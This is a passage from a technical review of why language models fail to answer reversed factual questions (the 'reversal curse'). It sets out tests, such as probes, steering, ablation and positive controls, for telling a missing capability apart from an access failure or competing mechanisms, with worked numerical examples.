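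Berglund and colleagues tried other training settings, a dataset more than ten times as large, and Meta's Llama 7B, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They found the same effect when they trained models on instructions. Models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered over 80% of the questions correctly, but models trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" got under 7%.

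The reversal curse is not limited to fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues describe work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic facts and found that they also failed completely when tested in reverse. Grosse and others estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. When the model had to continue from A, examples with A before B had far more influence than examples with B before A. These estimates rely on approximations and private models.

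### Why forward training leaves the reverse route empty

When a model trains on "A is B", the update makes B more likely after A, but it doesn't reward predicting A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer.

In their model, every name, description and relation is a single token, and a question consists of one entity and one relation. The layer gives both the same attention, so the logits are

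logits = ½ × (weights for the entity) + ½ × (weights for the relation)

The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. Among all the weights that produce correct answers to the training questions by a given margin, training tends towards those with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower for simple patterns.

Suppose we invent two people, Ines the lighthouse keeper and Otto the glassblower, and train a model only on "Ines is the keeper" and "Otto is the glassblower". The table shows the weights that follow from the proof. The theory fixes only their proportions, so they are scaled to whole numbers here.

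| Score given to | Ines in the question | Otto in the question | Keeper in the question | Glassblower in the question | Forward relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | −1 | −1 | **0** | **0** | −2 |
| Otto | −1 | −1 | **0** | **0** | −2 |
| Keeper | **7** | **−5** | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Glassblower | **−5** | **7** | 0 | 0 | +2 |

For the forward question "What is Ines?", "keeper" has a logit of ½ × (7 + 2) = 4.5 and every other answer has −1.5, so the model answers correctly. Ma and colleagues assume that the reverse relation has the same weights as the forward one with the signs flipped. For "Who is the keeper?", Ines and Otto then each have a logit of ½ × (0 + 2) = 1 and both descriptions have −1, so each name has a probability of 44%. The model has learned that the answer is a name, but not which name. With 30 people, the right name would be no more likely than any other, which is what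 Berglund and colleagues observed.

### What amplifying and removing can do with a zero

A route from descriptions to names would have to be in the four cells with bold zeros. Multiplying those zeros by 25 leaves them at zero. Multiplying every weight in the table by 10 makes the forward answers more certain, but Ines and Otto still tie, at 10 instead of 1.

Now suppose that Otto is famous and a separate mechanism adds 3 to his score on every question. When asked for the keeper, the model will answer "Otto" about 20 times as often as "Ines". Removing this mechanism restores the tie, and the model is right half the time. A missing capability produces this rise to chance, which would be only 3.3% with 30 names instead of two. A steering vector towards Ines would also make the model answer correctly, but only because the vector supplies the answer.

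The model stores the fact in the 7 in the Ines column, which links her to the keeper. Someone who knows both names can find the keeper by asking the forward question about each of them. "Keeper" scores 4.5 for Ines and −1.5 for Otto, so the keeper must be Ines. The model has a mechanism that uses the fact in the forward direction, but none that goes from "keeper" to "Ines".

The theorem is about a very simple model with fixed attention, in which each name is one token unrelated to the others and the two relations are assumed to be exact opposites. Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ten pairs and got the predicted pattern of weights. The theorem doesn't rule out that a deep model could in principle check each name before it answers, but the results on invented people suggest that models of the GPT-3 generation don't do this.

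### Filling the reverse block without giving the answers

Ma and colleagues also proved that adding a small set of identity statements to the training data fills the reverse block. These statements, such as "The name of Ines is Ines" and "The name of the keeper is the keeper", contain no information about who has which job.

The proof depends on which weights are cheapest. Let *l* be the strength of the link from each name to its description and *g* the strength of the reverse link. Let *f* and *m* be the links from names to themselves and from descriptions to themselves. For two people, the part of the nuclear norm that depends on these links is

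√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

Forward training requires only l = 1. With the other three at zero, the cost is 1, and adding a reverse link of g = 1 would raise it to 2, so training leaves g at zero. Identity statements also require f = 1 and m = 1. The cost is then √5 (about 2.24) if g = 0 but only 2 if g = 1, so filling in the reverse link becomes the simpler solution.

In the one-layer model, forward training alone demonstrably leaves the reverse route at zero. Training on such empty statements can therefore install the route even though they contain none of the answers. Reverse answers that appear after this training don't by themselves show that the route already existed and only needed activating.

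The evidence from a real language model is less clean. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on 100 randomly paired names of spouses. Training on forward facts alone left reverse accuracy at zero, and the improved recipe raised it to about 50%. But plain identity statements did not work. The successful recipe included lines like "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice", which name the reverse relation and make Alice the answer to a question about a wife. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% for one-token names, which were numbers, and 10% for three-token names.

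Some of the remaining errors may come from competing mechanisms. The same training lines can teach the model a shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so that it answers "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". Ma and colleagues saw this shortcut form within a few training steps, fade, and slowly grow again while the reverse route developed. Ablating the shortcut would show whether it was suppressing correct answers, but they did not try this.

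### Names that the model has to assemble

The many reversible facts in ordinary training data don't teach a model to reverse new ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace this failure to the way transformers represent people and things. They trained ordinary transformers on facts with six pairs of opposite relations. Facts about one set of entities appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn the rule. Each fact about a second set appeared in only one direction, and they tested the models on the other.

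When every entity had its own learned vector, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81–0.98, depending on depth and the number of entities. (This score averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 means the right answer always comes first.) When entities instead had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0% at every depth.

Wang and Sun propose two reasons. The first is that a transformer builds its representation of a person it reads about in the lower layers and of a person it is about to name in the upper layers, and nothing ensures that the two match. In the weight table, Ines's column (used when she is in the question) and her row (used when she is the answer) are likewise separate until training connects them, for example through identity statements.

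The second reason is that learning about one person disturbs what the model has learned about others with similar names. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of neurons that their names activate. One training step with step size η and loss L changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change intended for *a*. The second is the change intended for *b*, which affects *a* whenever the two patterns overlap. If α·β is half of ‖α‖², *a* also receives *b*'s change at half strength.

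To test the first reason, Wang and Sun changed the architecture so that the model predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. Reversal then worked, but less well in deeper models and when more people shared a name. Memory layers that keep similar names apart improved it further, but did not help without the first change. These experiments support the account, though Wang and Sun call it a conjecture. Their designs also relied on knowing in advance where each concept would be represented.

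Separate vectors may not be enough either. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry later used ordinary next-word training on three-token facts, nearly all of them shown in both directions, and still got almost no correct reversals. The studies differ in their data and models, and Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and reported the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, which favours success. It is safer to say that a transformer can learn to reverse stored facts under special conditions, but that the trained language models in these studies did not learn to and so lack the capability.

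### Training that makes the model predict the name

Several changes to training improve reversal. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts, such as names, in their normal order in the backwards copy. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained partly by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a new training objective raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

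Such repairs could have exposed an existing route or built a new one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two training methods to find which part of the training makes the difference. In masked training, the model fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. The other method keeps ordinary next-word prediction but puts a copy of the sentence, with some words blanked out, before the complete sentence. If A is blank in the copy, the model sees B before it has to produce A.

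They then repeated the training with one change, so that it never blanked out A, the name that the reverse question asks for.

| Test facts | Masked training | Next-word training with a blanked copy | Both methods, A never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Reversal worked only if the training made the model predict A. When training masked A and the relation but never B, the model could not produce B even in the forward direction, although B was visible in every example.

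Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for evidence that forward and reverse facts share one representation by comparing the internal states from which the model predicts the missing word. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. Given the difference between two states, a linear probe could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two other facts. With next-word training, the probe failed even when the two other facts were unrelated. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores the reverse as a separate entry.

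This evidence is weaker than the ablation. The forward state is about to produce B and the reverse state is about to produce A, so the two would differ somewhat even if both drew on one shared fact. The probe also detects only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether the model had merely learned that A and B go together by prompting it with B and the forward relation, where answering A would be false. It never answered A, so it had learned a directed link.

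The repair therefore counts as installing a capability. The training gave the model the answer to the reverse question by making it produce A after seeing B. Without that training, the model learned nothing in reverse, even though it trained on the same facts and saw many others in both directions. Under the held-out training test, the items that improved were ones the training had covered.

### Choosing from a list

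The strongest evidence that the capability is not missing comes from multiple-choice questions. In the WikiProfile benchmark, Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions with four options were easier than direct ones for 9 of 13 models and about equally hard for the other 4. They conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

However, a model can answer a reverse question using only forward facts if the question lists possible names. Given the options Ines and Otto, the model in the weight table can look up what each of them does and choose the one who matches. So if a model stores facts in only one direction, reverse questions with four options should be no harder for it than direct ones.

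Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about the invented people from Berglund and colleagues, then tested the models with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Order in training | What the question asks for | Open question | Four options |
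|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description (trained order) | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (reverse order) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name (trained order) | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (reverse order) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

If the models stored associations in both directions, multiple choice should work for both groups. It worked only for the people whose names came first in training. This fits a model that starts from each name and recalls the description that follows it. For the description-first people there is no such link from name to description, so the check fails. (The open scores measure overlap with the words of the right answer, so the 5–11% in the last row may come from common words.)

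Lin and colleagues then asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The written fact started with a name in 70–100% of cases. In one example, a model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Asked to match the work with one of four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed it and chose him. The models did the same with real celebrities, which shows that fine-tuning did not create this tendency.

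The third row shows a different kind of error. Those models can name the composer when given no options, but they fall to chance when they have to pick the right name from a list. The fact is stored and the models can retrieve it, so this is an access failure. Their habit of starting from names may be the competing mechanism, but Lin and colleagues did not try to remove it inside the model.

When they tried to train it away, they added a second group of description-first people, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about them. The models improved on new questions about the second group but stayed near chance on the first group. This test alone might suggest that the models lacked the first group's facts, yet models with the same kind of training could name most of those people when asked open-ended questions. So if training on other reversed examples doesn't help, that is only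 weak evidence that a reverse route is missing. Comparing right and random names is a stronger test, because it checks the model's scores for any trace of the route.

### Facts from ordinary training data

Results on real facts are harder to interpret because nobody outside the developer knows how the training text stated those facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked for the child of each of those parents, GPT-4 was right 33% of the time (28% according to a figure caption). It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

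Comparing 79% with 33% understates the difference, because the reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the forward direction. The 33% also comes from lenient scoring, which counted a question as correct if any of ten tries was correct. If every question were equally hard, a success rate of about 4% per try would produce that figure. Some successes may be guesses based on a shared surname.

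OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could explain some failures without any problem in storage. But Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. The most likely cause is that texts often introduce a celebrity and then mention the parents, and seldom do the opposite. Golovneva and colleagues point out that even trillions of words of training text don't solve the problem, because under Zipf's law a few names appear very often and most appear rarely. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order.

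On WikiProfile the gap is much smaller. For the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones without thinking. A model that could never answer reverse questions would score near zero on them, so GPT-5 must be able to recall most of these facts in reverse. It may well have learned to do so from other texts. For example, Wikipedia's page on a band may name the bassist, and the bassist's page may name the band. The benchmark labels a question "direct" or "reverse" by the order in a single passage, which may differ from the order elsewhere in the training data.

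An average gap also doesn't show how errors are spread across individual facts. Suppose that GPT-5 had seen 89% of the facts in both orders and answered reverse questions about them as well as direct ones, but had no way to recall the other 11% in reverse. Its reverse score would be 0.89 × 82.9%, or about 74%. The same score would result if every reverse question were slightly harder. Calderon and colleagues could distinguish these cases by counting the facts for which all eight reverse answers were wrong and all eight direct answers were right.

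### Thinking and facts in the prompt

Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2. We would expect this if the reverse route existed but the model needed more computation to use it, and Calderon and colleagues interpret the result this way.

It is also what you would expect if thinking let the model search forwards. If asked which band Bobby Paterson helped to form, the model could list several Scottish bands, recall the members of each, and stop when it finds him in Love and Money. Every step would use a fact in its trained direction. The search works when the model can produce a short list of candidates, as it often can for bands. Finding the child of an unknown woman, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, would be much harder.

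Reading the model's written reasoning would help to choose between these explanations. If correct reverse answers usually follow a list of candidates, the model is searching. If they are just as common when the model names no other candidates, or when it writes irrelevant text of the same length, a stored reverse route is more likely. If the explanation is search, GPT-5 with thinking can answer reverse questions that GPT-5 without thinking has no mechanism for, much as a model can count the letters in some words only by spelling them out first.

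Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 infers "B is A" perfectly well when the prompt contains "A is B". Coda-Forno and colleagues cite Lampinen and others (2025) for the broader finding that models use information in the prompt more flexibly than information in their parameters. So the reversal curse isn't a failure to understand that the relation works both ways.

Reversing a fact stated in the prompt is easier, though. If the prompt reads "Ines is the keeper. Who is the keeper?", attention can find the earlier "keeper" and copy the name beside it. That mechanism needs the sentence in the prompt and can't search the parameters. The reversal curse therefore shows that the model can't get from a description to a name when it has stored the fact only in the other order, not that it can't reverse facts in general.

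### Which diagnosis fits which setting

| Setting | Is the fact stored? | Best-supported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people seen in one order, open reverse question | Yes | Reverse route missing (absent capability) |
| Invented people seen name first, four names to choose from | Yes | Reverse route still missing, and the forward route finds the answer |
| Invented people seen description first, asked for the name from four options | Yes | Access failure, with a possible rival |
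| Wikipedia fact that a model recalls in reverse only with thinking | Yes | Access failure, or a missing route that a forward search replaces |
| Celebrity's parent named, child not named | Yes | Probably no reverse route, or a very weak one |
| Fact that fails in both directions, even after its original passage | No sign of it | Fact missing |

The first row is the clearest case of an absent capability in this literature because several independent kinds of evidence agree. The training data are known, the model's answers to forward questions show that it stored the facts, and the right name has no advantage over a random one. The repairs are consistent with this. In masked training, reversal appeared only when the model had to predict the name. Ma et al. and Wang and Sun got reversal without training on the reversed test facts, but they changed the other training data or the architecture,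 which can create a route that did not exist before. This conclusion applies only to immediate answers. A model that reasons before answering might list the 30 invented names and check each one, which the GPT-3 experiments could not test.

A comparison like the one for invented people would also help with the celebrities. If a model gives "Tom Cruise" no higher probability than other famous men after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", it probably lacks a route from the mother's name to the son's. If it gives his name a clearly higher probability but still ranks another answer first, some route exists, and researchers could then look for what outweighs it. They can run this test on open models such as Llama, where they can see the probability of every name.

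## Combining the tests to classify one error

Any single test can mislead, so a diagnosis needs several. For one error, a sensible order is:

1. Check that the question is fair and has one right answer.
2. Ask it again in the original wording, then try changes that add no information about the answer, such as other wordings, the fact's original context, or room to reason.
3. If a change works, the capability is present. Look inside the model for a rival, and weaken it to see whether the original question now gets the right answer.
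4. If nothing works, try amplifying components, steering and brief training. Run every failed test again on comparable errors where you already know that the model has the capability.
5. If the tests succeed on those errors, look for a reason in the training data why the mechanism could not have formed.

### What each diagnosis requires

Classifying an error as competition requires three findings. First, the model contains a mechanism that gives the right answer on other inputs too, because a component that favours the right answer only on the failing question may do so by luck. Second, another mechanism pushes towards the wrong answer. Third, changing the balance between the two makes the model answer correctly more often than chance.

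An error counts as an access failure only if the model succeeds under another wording, context or amount of computation, and no competing mechanism has been shown. The label covers both errors where a careful search found no competing mechanism and errors where nobody searched, so a diagnosis should state which applies.

We can classify an error as a missing capability only if every test fails to find the capability, counting only tests that have succeeded on a comparable case. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a missing capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having the capacity. For example, a model may miscount letters because it receives whole tokens, which the paper compares to a limit of perception. An explanation of why training could not have produced the mechanism strengthens a claim of absence, because it gives a reason to expect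 that tests nobody has run would also fail.

Many errors will meet none of these requirements and should be labeled "unresolved". Quirke applied a similar rule to individual experiments. A steering run on two-step arithmetic counted only if the model answered enough questions correctly without steering, if swapping the prompt changed the answer as expected, and if some steering strength changed the output while leaving correct answers intact. A run on Llama failed before any steering took place, so Quirke counted it neither for nor against the hypothesis.

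### The tests and their usual mistakes

| Test | Competition | Access failure | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question, restore its context or allow reasoning | Succeeds if the change weakens the rival | Succeeds under at least one version | Fails under every version |
| Sample the same question many times | Right answer appears, perhaps rarely | Right answer appears if some samples reach the mechanism | Right answer is no more common than a guess |
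| Compare the right answer's score with those of random wrong answers | Right answer beats the random ones but not the rival's | No lead under the failing wording | No lead under any wording |
| Train a probe to rank answers | Usually ranks the right one first | May rank the right one first | Performs at chance |
| Amplify sound components or remove the rival | Accuracy rises above chance | No change, or a rise to chance | No change, or a rise to chance |
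| Patch or steer activations | Repairs errors and keeps correct answers | Repairs errors if the patch supplies a missing cue | Repairs errors only by supplying the answer |
| Train briefly and test untrained items | Untrained items improve | Untrained items improve | Untrained items stay wrong |

In the next table, a false positive is a result that suggests the model has the capability when it doesn't. A false negative is a result that fails to show a capability the model has.

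| Test | Commonest false positive | Control | Commonest false negative | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, context, reasoning | A lucky guess or a hint in the new text | Equally many reruns of the original wording | Nobody tried the wording that works | The same changes on facts they are known to rescue |
| Sampling | A favourite guess that happens to be right | Many similar questions, scored against chance | The right answer is too rare to appear | Direct comparison of scores |
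| Comparing scores | The right answer is a more familiar word | The same comparison after an unrelated question | The rival lowers the right answer in particular | The same comparison with the rival removed |
| Probe | Surface cues, such as spelling | Wrong answers from the same source as the right ones | Wrong layer, or a signal that is not linear | The same probe on facts the model answers correctly |
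| Changing components | Components that fit the labels by chance | Random components and false labels | A backup component takes over | Backups held at their original outputs |
| Patching and steering | A vector that carries the answer or a general push | Patches with the same answer, and vectors fitted to shuffled labels | Wrong layer, strength or direction | The same method on errors where the capability is present |
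| Brief training | Training that teaches the skill | The same training on a model that lacks it | Training too weak, or facts hidden separately | The same training on facts hidden deliberately |

Controls can change how an error is classified. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know" and examined 139 wrong answers for which resampling had produced the right answer at least once. By their percentages, steering corrected about 10 of them, and a random vector with the same side effect on unrelated text corrected about 9. They interpret these changes as small pushes on answers that were nearly tied. Without the random vector, the 10 corrections could have been mistaken for recovered facts.

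Comparing scores also helps when a model fails because of the required answer format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model, trained only to continue text, that cannot answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations may still show that it has the relevant competence.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

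A model has a capability if at least one permitted change brings it out, and otherwise lacks it. One successful change is therefore enough to show that the capability is present, but showing that it is missing means ruling out every permitted change, including those nobody has tried. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so there are more than 10²⁴ ways to choose ten of them to amplify. More than one set may work. In Pythia 6.9B, Rai and colleagues raised accuracy on four closing parentheses to about 100% with either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads.

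The restoration must be well controlled. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity. Researchers can measure how often a test succeeds by mistake by running it on a model that lacks the capability, or with false labels, and counting the successes. Measuring how often a test misses a capability is much harder, because they can only check it against capabilities they already know how to find.

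Results on the WikiProfile benchmark show that a narrow set of tests can overstate how many facts a model lacks. GPT-5 failed both questions that restore the passage for 4.8% of the facts, yet with thinking it could answer questions about roughly a sixth of those facts. The proportion was similar for Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues note that the models may have inferred these facts or stored them in a way that the two questions missed.

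Positive controls, tests on cases where the capability is known to be present, turn a failure to repair errors into a bound. If a researcher steers a model on 32 errors of unknown cause and repairs none, the 95% confidence interval for the repair rate extends to 10.9%, as it did in Quirke's arithmetic experiment. Without positive controls, that interval is not evidence about whether the model has the capability.

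She then tries the same method on 32 comparable errors where she knows the capability is present, and repairs 24, or 75%. If a share *f* of the unknown errors also has the capability, the method should repair about 0.75*f* of them. So

0.75*f* ≤ 0.109, which gives *f* ≤ 15%

The 75% repair rate is uncertain, and at 57%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the upper limit on *f* is 19%. If the method had repaired only 3 of the 32 control errors, the limit would be above 100% and the failures would not rule out any value of *f*.

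More errors and a more sensitive method would lower the limit, but never to zero. The limit also holds only if the control errors resemble the unknown ones. Quirke had decided in advance to look for a success rate of 30%, which the 10.9% bound excludes. But the experiment had no positive control at the steered layer, so it gives no limit on *f*. For attempts to override an explicit instruction in real models, Quirke concludes that "absence is not licensed".

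### Adding up the evidence

When several tests give imperfect evidence, odds show how much they establish together. Suppose a model cannot name the bassist of a Scottish band, and you think it equally likely that the fact is stored or missing. You run two tests with these invented pass rates:

| Test | Passes if the fact is stored | Passes if the fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name from four options | 80% | 30% |
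| A probe ranking the name above other candidates | 60% | 15% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that the fact is stored by the ratio of its two rates. If the model passes both tests,

odds = 1 × (0.80 / 0.30) × (0.60 / 0.15) ≈ 10.7

and the probability is 10.7 / 11.7, or about 91%. This says only that the fact is probably present. Choosing between competition and access failure still requires a search for a rival.

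The 91% is too high if the same guess can pass both tests. Multiplying the ratios assumes that a model without the fact passes both tests in only 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of cases. But suppose the model vaguely associates the bassist's name with Scottish pop music and doesn't link him to this band. That association could lead the model to pick his name from the four options and the probe to rank his name first. If every false pass on the probe comes with a false pass on the four options, a model without the fact passes both tests 15% of the time. The odds then fall to (0.80 × 0.60) / 0.15 = 3.2, and the probability to 76%.

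A control that blocks the guess is more useful than another test that the guess can pass. The researcher could use only other Scottish musicians as wrong candidates. If this cut the probe's false passes from 15% to 3% and left its true passes at 60%, a pass on the probe alone would give odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

Failures can share a cause in the same way. If the model fails both tests, the odds that the fact is stored fall to (0.20 / 0.70) × (0.40 / 0.85), or 0.13, which is a 12% chance. But both tests might miss a stored fact for the same reason, such as an unusual spelling of the band's name. If every stored fact that fails the four-option question also fails the probe, the chance is 25%.

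The starting odds matter too. Among the WikiProfile facts that GPT-5 did not know without thinking, about seven were stored for every one that was not. For Gemma 3 1B, about one was stored for every six that were not. The two passes that raise the probability that a fact is stored from 50% to 91% would raise it to 99% for GPT-5 but only 63% for Gemma.

### GPT-2 XL's closing parentheses

GPT-2 XL fails only when the code needs three or four closing parentheses. The questions are fair, since each has exactly one right token.

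There is strong evidence of a working mechanism for prompts that need three closing parentheses. Rai and colleagues found a head in layer 30 that ranked the right token first on at least 70% of the prompts needing one, two or three. The head reads mainly from the open parenthesis that still needs closing. So a mechanism that works when the model succeeds is also active when it fails, which rules out a plain access failure.

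The balance test also succeeded, since amplifying ten heads repaired both failing sub-tasks. Amplifying 60 feed-forward neurons, which the researchers had ranked using the same right answers, had no effect on three parentheses. So amplifying components chosen using the right answers is not enough to repair the error. This comparison only partly makes up for the missing controls, which would have used random heads and false labels, because neurons may have less influence than heads.

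The error probably comes from competing mechanisms, but it does not meet the full requirements for that classification because nobody has located a rival mechanism. A researcher could settle the question by finding the components that favour the wrong token, weakening them gradually, and checking whether accuracy rises above chance before they are fully removed.

The classification is less certain for four parentheses. More than a dozen heads pass that sub-task and no other, so each may simply favour "))))". Only one head passes both this sub-task and another. It is also still unclear whether the heads track parentheses or line length. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

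### A fact learned in one direction

For the reversal curse, the first step is to check that the reverse question is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, in one dataset that Coda-Forno and colleagues used, the invented category "gruds" is a type of "abmes", as dogs are a type of mammal. A model is right not to call abmes a type of gruds. A valid reverse question would ask which categories belong to the abmes.

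Their simplest dataset avoids this problem because every relation has a defined inverse. It contains 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The models saw all but 200 of the facts in both directions, and after ordinary next-word training they could reverse almost none of those 200.

The models trained with blanked copies also provide a positive control. They answered nearly all of the same questions, so the questions can reveal a reverse route when one exists. Another useful control would be to ask the next-word models reverse questions about facts they had seen in both directions. If they failed those too, the problem could lie in the questions or in the models' general ability to recall these facts.

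Ma and colleagues also explain why the route did not form. They proved that forward training leaves the reverse block of the weight table at zero. This result depends on the training data, because identity statements can fill that block. They further proved that, in their model, reversal with these statements is equivalent to another kind of inference. For example, a model learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that a second person lives in Japan, and infers that the second person speaks Japanese too. Ordinary web text may contain many statements with the same effect.

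The tests indicate that errors on invented facts come from a missing capability, at least when the model answers immediately. The main doubt is that these studies relied mostly on outputs, scores and probes. Searching for components that weakly favour the right name, with facts learned in both directions as a positive control, would test this conclusion further.

Without more evidence, an error about a real person or band should be classified as "unresolved". The fact may have appeared in both orders in the training data, and a forward search can explain a correct choice from four options.

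### A medical error that a probe detects

Liu's medical errors are wrong samples on exam questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten samples. Random guessing among five options would get six or more right only 0.6% of the time, so it can't explain that result.

A fixed preference for an arbitrary option could explain a few cases. At the sampling temperature Liu used to identify the errors, the model's most common answer was right on 72.7% of the test questions and wrong on about 27%. If all of the wrong majorities came from such preferences, the preferences would also produce about 7 right majorities per 100 questions, because they would be wrong four times for every time they were right. The model would probably waver on those questions, so they could account for more than 7 in 73 of the errors Liu studied. Testing the same medical fact with a different question would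 help to identify them.

The probe adds little to the diagnosis because it detected only 34% of these errors. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal therefore appears mostly while the model is writing its answer, which suggests that the reasoning goes wrong at that stage.

Given the resampling result, the failure of steering is not evidence that the capability is missing. The probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering across questions (r = −0.002), so it did not predict where steering would help. Changing the prompt did not work either. The best of ten variants gained only 0.6 points, and asking the model to criticise and revise its answer lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%.

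This error counts as an access failure, because the model often reaches the right answer and nobody has shown a competing mechanism. Such a mechanism may still cause some of the wrong answers. To look for one, a researcher could take a wrong answer and resample the rest of it starting after each sentence in turn. If the continuations are mostly right before one sentence and mostly wrong after it, the researcher could test individual attention heads at that sentence, as Li and colleagues did for wrong names in word puzzles. The diagnosis would change to competition if a head directly favoured the wrong continuation and removing that head restored the right one.
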